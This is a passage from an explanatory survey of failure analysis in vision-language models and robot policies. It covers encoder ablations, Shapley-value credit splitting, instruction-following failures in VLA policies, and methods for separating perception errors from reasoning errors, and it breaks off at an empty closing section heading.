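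The effect of replacing the vision encoder also depends on the language model's earlier training. Brown and colleagues found that pretrained and randomly initialized encoders led to similar VLMs when the language model started from scratch. When they added vision to a language model already trained on text, the pretrained encoder did worse than the randomly initialized one, mostly on printed text, charts and questions that depend heavily on the image.

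Adding an encoder also makes a model larger, so Brown and colleagues tested whether size alone explains the encoder's benefit. They gave the same 0.4 billion parameters to different parts of a VLM with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, and trained every version from scratch with the same total computation.

| Where the 0.4 billion parameters go | Visual questions (%) | Text and charts in images (%) |
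|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (no encoder) | 39.0 | 25.2 |
| Separate encoder | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| Wider language model | 38.6 | 29.3 |
| Deeper language model | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| Image tokens only, first eight decoder layers | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| Image tokens only, last eight decoder layers | 35.1 | 23.3 |
| All tokens, separate branch in first eight layers | 42.3 | 30.8 |

The extra parameters help most when they work early and only on image tokens, so size does not explain the benefit. Under those conditions, they don't need to be in a separate encoder. This fits Harwath and colleagues' finding that the first quarter of an encoder-free Gemma model behaves like an encoder. It also makes earlier comparisons of models with and without encoders harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues' comparison, for example, changed the pretraining, the parameters reserved for images and the position of those parameters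 at the same time.

Comparing published sizes of a model may also fail to isolate the effect of the language model, because in some families the encoder grows too. Chandhok and colleagues could attribute the narrower gap on dog breeds to a larger decoder because the encoder probe's results hardly changed. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists 375 comparisons between two sizes of a model, and in 104 of them the encoders also differ in size. In those involving InternVL3.5, the larger model's encoder is about twenty times as big.

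### Two changes, four models

Suppose a company upgrades both the encoder and the language model of its invoice reader, and accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. To find out which upgrade deserves the credit, its engineers build the two missing combinations. These are invented accuracies:

| | Old language model | New language model |
|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | 50 | 60 |
| New encoder | 54 | 80 |

If the engineers change the encoder first, that change adds 4 points and changing the language model then adds 26. If they change the language model first, that adds 10 points and changing the encoder then adds 20. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the encoder looks almost irrelevant when it is changed first and like the main improvement when it is changed second.

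The disagreement comes from the interaction between the two changes:

80 − 60 − 54 + 50 = 16.

The upgrades add 4 and 10 points separately but 30 together, which is 16 more than the sum of the individual gains. The old encoder might blur small digits while the old language model garbles long numbers, so the system would correctly read an invoice with a long number in small print only after both upgrades.

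The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each part's contribution over every order. With two parts there are two orders:

encoder: (4 + 20) / 2 = 12
language model: (10 + 26) / 2 = 18.

The rule splits the 16 points of interaction equally, 8 to each part, so the credits now add up to the full 30 points and nobody has to choose an order. This equal split is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't measure how much of the original error either part caused.

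Two other invented cases make the problem plain. In both, the old system scores 50 and the fully upgraded one 72:

| | Only the encoder is new | Only the language model is new | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either upgrade is nearly enough | 70 | 70 | 11 |
| Neither works alone | 50 | 50 | 11 |

The Shapley values are identical in both cases, but the company can buy only one upgrade in the upper case, while doing so in the lower case would waste money. Engineers therefore need all four accuracies to tell which case they are in.

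Even the four accuracies aren't enough to identify a mechanism. The 16 points in the invoice example could also arise if the old encoder preserved every digit and the new language model worked better with the new encoder's vectors. A probe on the old encoder, restricted to the invoices that only the full upgrade gets right, would help separate the two explanations.

Yang and colleagues' 210 VLMs contain real examples of such a table. This one shows average scores over their 11 benchmarks:

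| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 224 pixels | 47.83 | 49.76 |
| MetaCLIP 2 (largest version), 378 pixels | 47.08 | 52.56 |

The larger encoder lowers the score by 0.75 points with Qwen3 and raises it by 2.80 with the other language model. An experimenter who had tried only Qwen3 would have concluded that the encoder wasn't limiting the model's performance. But the same MetaCLIP 2 encoder at 224 pixels scored 48.84 with Qwen3, better than CLIP. The apparent mismatch with Qwen3 may therefore come from the higher resolution or from chance differences between training runs, rather than the encoder itself.

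## Where do robot policies and embodied agents fail?

Researchers also freeze and retrain parts of robot policies, scoring the policies on whether the robot completes its tasks. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned nine VLMs into policies with as few additions as possible. They placed one trainable token after the image and instruction, and a small network converted that token's final vector into the next few arm movements. These additions make up less than 1% of each policy's parameters. The policy gets a single camera image and no readings from the arm's joints, so all its information about the scene passes through the image encoder.

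### What freezing the encoder costs

In Calvin, a simulated tabletop, the robot gets five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes. The policies were trained in three versions of the environment and tested in a fourth, which differs mainly in its colours.

| Model | Everything trained | Encoder frozen | Word embeddings frozen | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
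| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.856 | 2.855 | 3.849 | 1.381 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.057 | 2.823 | 3.874 | 1.769 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 3.506 | 0.495 | 3.485 | 1.129 |

The pattern was the same on SimplerEnv, where policies are trained on recordings of a real robot and tested in simulation. Freezing the encoder lowered the score by 21 to 42 percentage points, while freezing the word embeddings changed it by at most three. With its encoder frozen, the 7B model still had 7.6 billion trainable parameters, twice as many as the whole 3B model, but it did much worse than the fully trained 3B model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vision module, not the language component, is the main bottleneck.

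The ablation doesn't support that conclusion's claim about language. Word embeddings are only the decoder's lookup table of input vectors for text, and in the 7B model they account for about half a billion of 8.3 billion parameters. Every run still trained the decoder's layers, which combine the instruction with the image and feed the action token. A model trained on web text already has different vectors for "carrot" and "spoon", so robot data had little to add to the table. Comparing vision with language would have required freezing the decoder's layers and training the encoder alone.

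Whether vision is the bottleneck depends on what "bottleneck" means. The encoder clearly has to adapt, but that doesn't show that it was failing to register the scene. PaliGemma with its pretrained encoder frozen completed fewer than half as many tasks as the same architecture trained from scratch on robot data alone. The pretrained encoder presumably registers more about a table of objects than one trained only on robot footage, so the low score is more likely because the rest of the policy could not learn to turn the encoder's vectors into movements. Increasing image width from 224 to 768 pixels lowered the frozen 7B policy's score from 2.823 to 2.693, which suggests that lost detail was not its main problem.

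### Teaching the encoder about movement

Zhang and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that the encoder only needs to adapt to simulated images. They converted the movements in BridgeV2, a set of real-robot recordings, into tokens and trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict them as if it were answering a question. They then built policies from the trained model and tested them on SimplerEnv. The table gives success rates in per cent.

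| Training on robot actions before the policy stage | Encoder frozen in the policy stage | Encoder trained in the policy stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 56.3 |
| Decoder only | 28.0 | 56.3 |
| Decoder and encoder | 45.7 | 59.4 |

The extra training used only real images, and the encoder still gained a great deal from it. The researchers infer that features suited to answering questions lack what fine control of an arm requires. Unlike the experiment with word embeddings, this one varies the decoder's training. But the policy stage trains the decoder on BridgeV2 in every case, so an earlier round on the same recordings was largely redundant for it. An encoder that stays frozen in the policy stage could learn from the robot recordings only in that earlier round.

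It's also unclear whether the encoder learned cues for movement or adapted to the robot's camera angle and cluttered tables. Training it on the same recordings with questions about the pictures, then freezing it, would help distinguish the two.

Zhang and colleagues also tried another form of question training, in which the encoder could adapt again afterwards. None of the seven kinds of extra training improved the best Calvin score. Training on pointing, for example, made Qwen2.5-VL-3B about 20% better at pointing, but the policy built from it scored 3.783 instead of 3.856. A VLM's general ability did not reliably predict policy performance either. Across the nine VLMs, the correlation between the two was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark. These correlations are rough because the ability scores for three of the nine come from different tests.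 Still, finding that a VLM points badly is not enough to show that this is why the robot built on it misses.

### When the instruction names a different object

A robot can also fail by reaching for the wrong object. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene fixed and changed only the instruction. Each of their simulated scenes, from the LIBERO-Object set, contains six groceries and a basket and has one usual instruction, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". They replaced "ketchup" with "milk" or another grocery on the table. Every replacement was visible, within reach and present in the training data.

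The tests covered two VLA policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which produce movements with a separate action network. They also covered two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict video frames as well as movements. The table gives the percentage of trials.

| Setting and policy | Goes for the new target | Completes the task with it | Goes for the old target | Completes the task with it |
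|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

π0.5 succeeds in 98.2% of LIBERO-Object trials with the usual instructions, so an ordinary test does not reveal the problem. The new object was not too hard to handle in simulation, where π0.5 completed the task 88% of the time when it went for that object, compared with 80% for the old target. On the real robot, the completion rate for new targets was only a little over half, so difficulty with handling may have added to the failures there.

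### Does the instruction have any effect?

The policies don't ignore language altogether. Jiang and colleagues replaced the nouns in the instructions with random ones, or the whole instruction with a random sentence on the pattern of "Please inspect the purple lamp carefully", and counted how often the robot still did the original task. These are the results for π0.5 in per cent:

| Task set | Usual instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
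|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 98.2 | 96.6 | 64.9 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.0 | 81.5 | 11.7 |

In LIBERO-Object, the policy still does the usual task in about two thirds of trials when given an unrelated instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, a nonsense instruction ruins performance. The tasks there differ more in their goals than in which objects are on the table, so the scene reveals less about the task. This difference fits the explanation that policies learn to rely on the scene wherever the training data makes this possible. However, a strange instruction may also disrupt a policy, so a drop in success is weak evidence that the policy understood the original instruction.

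The researchers also converted the action network's intermediate vectors into movements at each layer, much as the logit lens converts vectors into words, and measured how far a changed instruction q shifted them:

D = ‖a_q − a_original‖² / d,

where a is the predicted sequence of movements and d its length. Random sentences generally shifted the predictions most, another object on the table less, and an object that was not there least. D has no direction, so it can't show whether the arm moved any closer to the milk.

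### A probe that reads the instruction

Linear probes identified the new target almost perfectly in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the policies encode the changed target but fail to act on it. But the probes read the average of the vectors at the instruction's tokens, and the instructions were identical apart from the target's name, so a probe only had to detect which grocery was named. Almost any model that didn't erase its input would pass, including one that had never connected the word "milk" with the carton on the table.

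The probe rules out the explanation that the policy loses the word, but leaves others open. Unlike an input-matched probe, it didn't cover the positions that produce the movement. It also didn't test whether the image tokens over the carton indicate that the carton is the target. Surprisingly, probes could also identify the scene from the instruction's tokens. The wording doesn't reveal the scene, so the instruction vectors must have absorbed information from the image.

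That absorbed information became more prominent with robot training. Jiang and colleagues split the instruction vectors into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation the scene explains beyond what the target explains:

U_scene = R²(scene and target) − R²(target).

They calculated the target's share in the same way. After fine-tuning, the scene's share rose and the target's share fell for all 12 components at every layer they analysed from the second onward.

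They also estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the action network through attention. In π0.5, instruction tokens accounted for 26–28% of the total on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. The researchers call this a weak contribution, but the LIBERO figure is hard to call weak, because the instruction is short, there are hundreds of image tokens, and choosing between six groceries takes very little information. In one example, attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up.

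Jiang and colleagues say that none of this establishes a causal mechanism. Activation patching could come closer to establishing one. For example, an investigator could copy the vectors for "milk" from a scene where milk is the usual target and see whether the arm turns to the milk.

According to Jiang and colleagues' summaries, two earlier studies found similar behaviour. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang and colleagues, 2026) also gave VLA policies alternative instructions in fixed scenes and found that they often failed to follow them. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found that probes could read the type of prompt from π0.5 even though changing the prompt had little effect on its behaviour. That study also injected vectors into running policies, which gives better evidence of what drives the movement, and found a strong reliance on the image. The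 finding that policies often fail to follow changed instructions is therefore well supported, and Jiang and colleagues extend it to world-action models. The cause is less certain and may vary between models. *VLA-Trace* (2026) used attention knockouts and found that inputs control the action through different routes in different models.

### Reaching an object and choosing it

These findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the task, even though *VLM4VLA* attributes the problem to vision and *Encoded but Not in Control* describes policies that depend on vision too much. Training the encoder on robot data improves how well a policy finds and handles an object, whereas the changed instructions test which object it goes for. π0.5 can handle an object well but choose the wrong one, as it did whenever it put the old target neatly into the basket.

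Part of the apparent conflict also comes from the tests. In SimplerEnv, each of the four scenes has a single task, such as picking up a carrot. A policy that ignored the instruction could get full marks, so we can't learn much about instruction following by freezing a language component there. Calvin is a better test because the robot has to do several different tasks in one environment and must use the instruction to select the right one. Policies with frozen word embeddings did well there, which suggests that such embeddings are good enough for choosing a task when the training data requires the policy to choose.

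The two results may have a common source. The robot training that adapts the encoder to tabletops also repeatedly shows the policy which object goes with which scene. Unlike the model that calls a blue banana yellow, such a policy learns its expectation from robot data rather than text. If the results do share this source, a policy with a fully trained encoder could be more skilful but also more likely to go for the usual target. Neither study tested this. Changing the target for Zhang and colleagues' policies, both with the encoder frozen and with it trained, would test it directly.

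### Agents that plan in words

Some robot systems use a general VLM to write a plan in words, and other software carries it out. Researchers can then look for the error by reading what the model wrote. In one benchmark for such agents, the model has to describe the scene, reflect on its past actions, reason about the goal, write a plan and convert the plan into executable actions. The developers assign errors by stage:

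- **Perception error:** the description of the scene is wrong, for example because it names an object that isn't there.
- **Reasoning error:** the reflection or the reasoning is wrong, for example because the model decides too early that it has finished.
- **Planning error:** the plan or the list of actions is wrong, for example because a step is missing or the gripper's position is off.

One analysis covered 110 failed episodes of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In household tasks, 4% of errors were in perception, 41% in reasoning and 55% in planning. In tabletop manipulation, 33% were in perception and 44% in planning.

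The 4% reflects the design of the household tasks more than GPT-4o's vision. The model can issue a command such as "find an apple", and the simulator takes it to one whether or not the model has seen it. GPT-4o completed 58.0% of these tasks without images and 56.3% with them. Since the tasks hardly require images, few failures can come from misreading them. In manipulation tasks, by contrast, removing the images cut success from 28.9% to 16.2%.

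Even the 33% for manipulation comes from a model that received the objects' coordinates and images with numbered boxes drawn around the objects. Without the boxes, GPT-4o's success on the basic tasks fell from 39.6% to 27.1%. The planning category also includes inaccurate gripper positions. If the model describes the scene correctly but misjudges how a block is turned, this visual error may first appear in the list of actions and count as a planning error.

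*BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different breakdown of errors for the same model, GPT-4o. It has 4,469 questions, most of which test one of 14 skills, such as pointing to the handle of a tap, predicting the path of a gripper or choosing the next step in a task. Of the errors analysed, 54.8% were perceptual, 22.4% were reasoning errors, and the rest were mixed.

These are errors on questions, not failed robot runs, and the choice of questions affects the shares. Six of the 14 skills consist of pointing to something or drawing a box around it, which leaves little room for reasoning errors. But Qi and colleagues report that perceptual errors also outnumber reasoning errors in spatial reasoning and task planning. In one of their examples, a model had to locate a journal but mistook a poster for it, and so drew the wrong conclusion about its position. In task planning, the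 most common problem was failing to recognise an action in a video.

They also broke 35 longer simulated episodes into steps that each test one skill. Pointing, drawing boxes and spatial reasoning accounted for 88% of GPT-4o's failures on these steps. That total doesn't separate errors in seeing from errors in reasoning, since a wrong answer about left and right can come from either.

A follow-up test offers some support for the diagnosis. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5 tools that detect objects, estimate depth and draw trajectories, and its score on the benchmark rose by 9.12 points. But the tools also included a notebook for past events and facts about how things move, such as which way to turn a handle, so the gain can't be credited to better perception alone.

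### Blaming the first unusable output

A robot system made of separate modules gives investigators more to inspect than a written plan does. Fu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *NovaPlan*, describe one that works roughly as follows:

1. A VLM proposes the next action, such as placing the green block on the orange one.
2. A video model generates several clips of a human hand doing this, starting from the current camera image.
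3. A VLM rejects clips with impossible or irrelevant motion and selects one.
4. Other software estimates depth in the clip, tracks the object in three dimensions, chooses a grasp and converts the track into arm movements. If the track is unstable, the system follows the hand in the clip instead.
5. After the movement, a VLM compares the real scene with the clip's last frame and, if necessary, proposes a repair.

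When an action fails, the researchers attribute the failure to the first module whose output the next one can't reliably use. If the depth estimate is distorted and the tracker then produces a useless path, they count it as a depth estimation failure. Someone has to judge whether each output was usable, which is feasible for a depth map or a video clip. The method doesn't require rerunning the trial with a corrected output, which *ReCast* does for software agents.

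The researchers applied it to 30 trials of stacking blocks, sorting colours and searching drawers. The table shows how often each module failed, so the figures don't add up to 100.

| Module | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Tracking in three dimensions | 20.0 |
| Depth estimation | 12.9 |
| Calibration of the hand's path | 6.7 |
| Choosing and carrying out the grasp | 5.9 |
| Selecting a clip | 1.2 |
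| Checking the result | 1.2 |
| Video generation, finding object and hand outlines, planning repairs | 0.0 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the weak point is measuring positions and distances rather than planning. This is close to Zhang and colleagues' view that general visual features don't suit precise movement, and Fu and colleagues' evidence comes from outputs that people could check.

Video generation had zero recorded failures, but the researchers counted a failure only if every clip in a set was unusable. In a harder assembly task with oddly shaped parts, only 17 of 64 clips were physically possible in one layout and 16 of 40 in another. Under this rule, an unreliable module has no recorded failures as long as a later one filters out its mistakes. The filter has a failure rate of 1.2%, but when the researchers removed the picture of the object's motion from its input, its share of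 correct choices fell from 98.8% to 42.4%. A module that rarely fails may still be doing a difficult job that the rest of the system depends on.

The result also depends on what investigators count as usable. If a depth map is slightly distorted, they may disagree about whether to blame the depth estimate or a tracker that should have handled the distortion. A trial can also succeed despite a module's failure. The system completed 76.7% of the trials when it could attempt repairs, but only 50.0% when the researchers made it stop at the first failed check.

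### Grasps that slip

The categories of perception, reasoning and planning cover errors in what an agent's model writes. They miss little in the manipulation benchmark with the 110 failures, because a simulator plans and carries out the arm's motion once the model has written the target positions. A real robot can choose the right object, plan correctly and still drop it, and none of the three categories covers that failure.

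*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) tested four policies on a cheap desktop arm with imprecise motors and some play in its joints. Three are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, and the fourth, ACT, is an imitation-learning policy without vision-language pretraining. Each policy attempted each of four tasks 20 times, for a total of 320 trials. The last four columns show the percentage of failed trials that had each problem.

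| Policy | Success (%) | Failed trials | Unstable grasp | Repeated useless motion | State mismatch | Poor alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 33.75 | 53 | 94 | 92 | 98 | 15 |
| SmolVLA | 32.5 | 54 | 93 | 94 | 70 | 7 |
| Wall-X | 51.25 | 39 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 56.25 | 35 | 91 | 91 | 46 | 14 |

In a state mismatch, the policy acts as if the scene were different from what it is, for example by going through the motions of transporting an object it never picked up. Yu and Qiu write that each failed trial has one primary label, but the percentages add up to far more than 100, so most trials must have several. The table therefore can't show what went wrong first. A single missed grasp could produce three of the labels if the gripper closes on air, the arm moves to the box empty and the policy then repeats the motion.

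This affects the researchers' comparison of "semantic" and "execution" failures. They count state mismatches as semantic failures, and unstable grasps and repetition as execution failures. A policy that chose the right block, failed to grasp it and carried on would therefore have a semantic failure, even though it had understood the task. Under NovaPlan's rule, that trial would count as a grasp failure.

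The scheme also has no label for going to the wrong object, the failure that Jiang and colleagues found to be so common. The hardest task, putting the pink block on a plate and removing the others, had success rates of 0–10%. Of the 77 failed trials, 75 are labeled as unstable grasps. In some of these trials, the robot may also have reached for the wrong block, but the labels wouldn't show it.

Calling a grasp unstable doesn't explain why it failed. The arm may have missed the commanded position, or the policy may have commanded the wrong position because it misjudged where the block was. The hardware can't be the whole explanation, since human operators steered the same arm through 100 demonstrations of each task, and π0.5 moved a pen successfully in 19 of 20 trials. But people can correct for a loose joint as they steer. Recording the commanded position and the actual positions of the gripper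 and object as the gripper closes would distinguish a motor fault from a visual one.

The policies also differed in how often they recovered from mistakes. π0.5 recovered from 8 of 26 mid-trial failures, and SmolVLA from 1 of 31. In the packing task, where the robot had to put several snacks into a box, π0.5 recovered from 6 of 12 failures and completed 11 of its 20 trials, while SmolVLA never recovered and completed 2.

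## How can an evaluation separate perception errors from reasoning errors?

People outside the company that built a closed model can only change its input and read its output. They can't probe its vectors or block its attention heads. Input-output tests can often separate perception errors from reasoning errors, but they can't show which component caused a perception error.

Suppose a VLM receives a photograph of a junction where the light is red, and answers "yes" when asked whether the driver may go. An evaluator has five main options:

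- Replace the photograph with a correct description, such as "The light facing the driver is red." If the model still answers "yes", its reasoning is at fault.
- Have the model describe the photograph first, then answer from its own description. If it writes that the light is green, the perception error is on the page.
- Ask sub-questions about what is visible, such as how many lights there are and what colour each one is.
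- Pose a whole set of problems twice, as images and as equivalent text, and compare the scores. This works best for things like board games, where text can carry everything that matters.
- Remove the image and ask anyway. This blind baseline shows how much of the score needs no vision at all.

The blind baseline can be high, as it was for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro. TechTalks' *Why vision-language models fail on simple visual tests* (2024) reports that Gemini answered 42% of the questions in the multimodal benchmark MMMU without the images.

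### Describing first and reasoning second

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, applied the describe-first test to puzzles in the style of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In these puzzles the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. AI companies cite ARC scores as evidence of reasoning ability, but the researchers suspected that models were misreading the pictures. They used three datasets:

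- **Mini-ARC:** small coloured grids, for which the model has to produce the transformed grid.
- **ACRE:** six scenes that show which objects make a board light up, followed by new combinations of objects to judge.
- **Bongard-LOGO:** two groups of line drawings, one of which shares a concept that the other lacks, followed by new drawings to sort.

In the ordinary one-stage test, the model receives the example pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) and a new input xₙ₊₁, all as images where possible. In the two-stage test, a model g first describes each image separately, so a description can't contain a comparison between images. A second model then receives each image with its description, so x becomes (x, g(x)). The table gives success rates in per cent.

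| Dataset, weaker model and stronger model | Weaker model alone | With its own descriptions | With the stronger model's descriptions | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o and o1 | 8.05 | 20.13 | 31.54 | 52.03 |
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.05 | 20.13 | 32.89 | 34.22 |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o and o1 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o | 22.0 | 34.5 | 82.5 | 93.0 |

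A model's own descriptions add 11 to 12.5 points. Most of this gain comes from the text, since withholding the images at the second stage lowered scores by only 3 points on Bongard-LOGO and 2.5 on ACRE. A weaker model given a stronger model's descriptions closes most of the gap between them. The exception is o1 on Mini-ARC, where the researchers suspect o1 was trained on the puzzles. They conclude that perception explains most of the difference between weak and strong models.

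The paper gives no chance scores. Sorting a Bongard drawing means choosing between two groups, and an ACRE query has three possible answers. If the researchers scored each ACRE query separately, LLaVA-1.5's 34.5% is about what guessing would achieve.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on samples of 50 or 100 puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. These are the totals over the three datasets:

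| Earliest error | Images only | With the model's own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 103 | 62 |
| Reasoning | 17 | 34 |
| All wrong answers | 120 | 96 |

Perception came first in 86% of the failures without descriptions and 65% of those with them. The paper's summary figure is about 80%.

The descriptions removed 41 perception errors but only 24 wrong answers, because the number of reasoning errors doubled. On some puzzles the model evidently failed at both perception and reasoning, but the classification counts only the earliest error. The 86% is therefore the share of failures in which perception went wrong first, which is larger than the share that correct perception would fix. The classification also assumes that the written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is somewhat subjective.

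### What a description adds and leaves out

The argument from the two-stage test assumes that describing a picture involves no reasoning. Describing each image separately helps, but the model still chooses which features to mention, and choosing the relevant ones is part of solving the puzzle. The Mini-ARC prompt even includes a statement that the observations should help later models "discover transformation rules", along with a request for additional patterns. When o1 writes the descriptions, some of the benefit may come from its better judgement about which features matter.

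A description can also misstate information needed to solve a puzzle. In one example from the paper, the position of a yellow cell determines how far to rotate a green figure, but the description puts the yellow cell in the wrong place and part of the green figure one row too high. A solver working only from this text wouldn't know the yellow cell's correct position, and an evaluator who didn't check the description could mistake the failure for bad reasoning.

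Some of GPT-4o's perception errors on Mini-ARC may have nothing to do with an image encoder. The prompt defines 0 as the background and other values as colours, and the sample description refers to "cells with value 3", so the model may have worked at least partly from digits.

Correct descriptions written by people avoid the copying errors, but the writer still has to decide what to include. A writer who puts "The light facing the driver is red" has already selected the relevant light for the model. A longer description that covers both lights, the cyclist and the parked van leaves that selection to the model, although it is harder to write and still incomplete. An evaluator can test the model with both versions to see how much the writer's selection contributes to its performance.

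### Sub-questions about a puzzle

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, used sub-questions instead. Their benchmark has 1,500 IQ-style puzzles, such as completing a sequence or finding the odd one out. Two thirds use abstract shapes and the rest use pictures of real objects. On the abstract puzzles, people scored 90.4% and 14 models averaged 27.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The best model, o3, could crop, enlarge and rotate the image and run code, and it scored 50.2%. Without o3, the average is 25.8%.

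For puzzles that a model got wrong, the researchers asked two kinds of sub-question. A perception question came with the image and covered one visible fact, such as the number of red circles. A reasoning question came as text only and supplied both the facts and the rule, for example that each element rotates clockwise by 45°, then asked for the missing result. These are the averages for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small Qwen2.5-VL models:

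| What the model failed | Share of wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|
| At least one perception question, but not the reasoning question | 55.8 |
| The reasoning question, but no perception question | 1.1 |
| Both | 43.1 |

Together, the last two rows show that the models failed the reasoning question for 44% of these puzzles. That makes it hard to accept Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that the bottleneck is almost entirely perceptual. The reasoning question contains no image to misread, so the failures in the last row can't be mostly perception errors that spread into the reasoning, as the researchers suggest.

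The 1.1% is small largely because of how the scoring works. To land in that row, a model has to pass every perception question about the puzzle, and the average failure rates for these questions ran from 31% for colour to 74% for counting. If a puzzle has three such questions and the model fails each one half the time, independently, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

Most puzzles would then show a perception failure whether or not it caused the wrong answer. Asking the same questions about puzzles the model solved would provide a comparison. In a preliminary analysis, *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026) found that a leading model had misread the picture in 29% of the reasoning questions it answered correctly, so a misreading doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

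The reasoning question also supplies the rule, although finding the rule is the hard part of many IQ puzzles, so a model that can apply a rule but not discover one would pass. Every percentage in the breakdown by model is a multiple of 1/55, which suggests 55 wrong answers per model. If so, a share of 56% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

In *VRIQ*, the failure rates for single facts are more reliable than the split between perception and reasoning, and more useful to a developer. The models failed most often on counting, followed by depth (67.5%), shape (60%) and position (58%). *Caption This, Reason That* (Weng, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) also reports that advanced models have a significant gap in spatial understanding, though they score close to the maximum on tasks such as identifying categories.

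### The same board as a picture and as text

Board games suit these tests because the rules are explicit and a program can check every answer. *Seeing Without Understanding* (Jin, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of games including chess and Gomoku, tested separately whether models could read a board, apply the rules and think ahead. Misread pieces tended to shift together in the same direction. This looks more like a fault in assigning positions than in recognising pieces, and a sub-question such as "Is there a bishop?" would not detect it. The models also broke rules on boards they had read perfectly, and they were much better at checking a completed move than at predicting whether a move was possible.

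Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, put numbers on such stages with a benchmark called GridProbe. Its main game is Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A maze without boxes serves as an easier second game. Every board exists as a picture and as a grid of text symbols, and the prompts differ only in the sentence that explains the format. The researchers define the visual cost of a task as

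Δ = accuracy from text − accuracy from the image.

The table shows percentage accuracy, first from the image and then from text. In the last two columns, the model sees the updated board after at most three moves. The closed models, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, predicted moves only on the smaller boards.

| Model | Row and column of a marked cell | Result of one move | Solving Sokoban | Solving the maze |
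|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 89.7 / 99.2 | 99.4 / 98.2 | 81.3 / 85.3 | 99.6 / 96.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 87.1 / 84.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 23.3 / 83.3 | 50.0 / 81.0 | 5.8 / 32.4 | 46.7 / 84.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 29.6 / 81.2 | 28.7 / 28.7 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 32.0 / 14.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.8 / 24.6 | 23.7 / 30.0 | 0.4 / 5.3 | 8.9 / 65.8 |

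All three open models fail at Sokoban from images, but for different reasons. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking can predict moves from text, but does much worse from images. In 78% of its wrong predictions from images, it also misplaced the player's starting cell. Printing row and column numbers along the edge of the picture raised the model's accuracy at locating cells from 23.3% to 75.4%, so its main problem is counting rows and columns.

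To check this diagnosis, the researchers trained only the model's encoder and connector, using questions about reading boards. Its success rate at Sokoban from images rose to 20.4%. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a related model that can't predict moves even from text, learned to locate cells with perfect accuracy from the same training data, but its move predictions from images stayed at chance.

The remaining open models are near chance at predicting a move in either format. But when the researchers left out the board and stated what the two cells ahead of the player contained, three of the four, including the two in the table, were right 89–98% of the time. These three could use the rules but couldn't find the relevant cells in a grid of text. Zhang and colleagues classify the errors on the full board as failures to apply rules, but they could equally count as failures to read the board. Whether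 an error counts as perception or reasoning therefore depends partly on how the evaluator defines the two.

The order of the checks also affects the label. GridProbe tests for rule failures first, and a model that fails this test gets that label even if it also reads pictures badly. GridProbe also labels InternVL3.5-8B a rule failure on the maze, but replacing the picture with text raises the model's success rate from 8.9% to 65.8%, the largest such gain in the table for solving either game. A model that solves about two thirds of the mazes from text must be able to use the rules to some extent, even if it fails the one-move test.

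### Scores too low to compare

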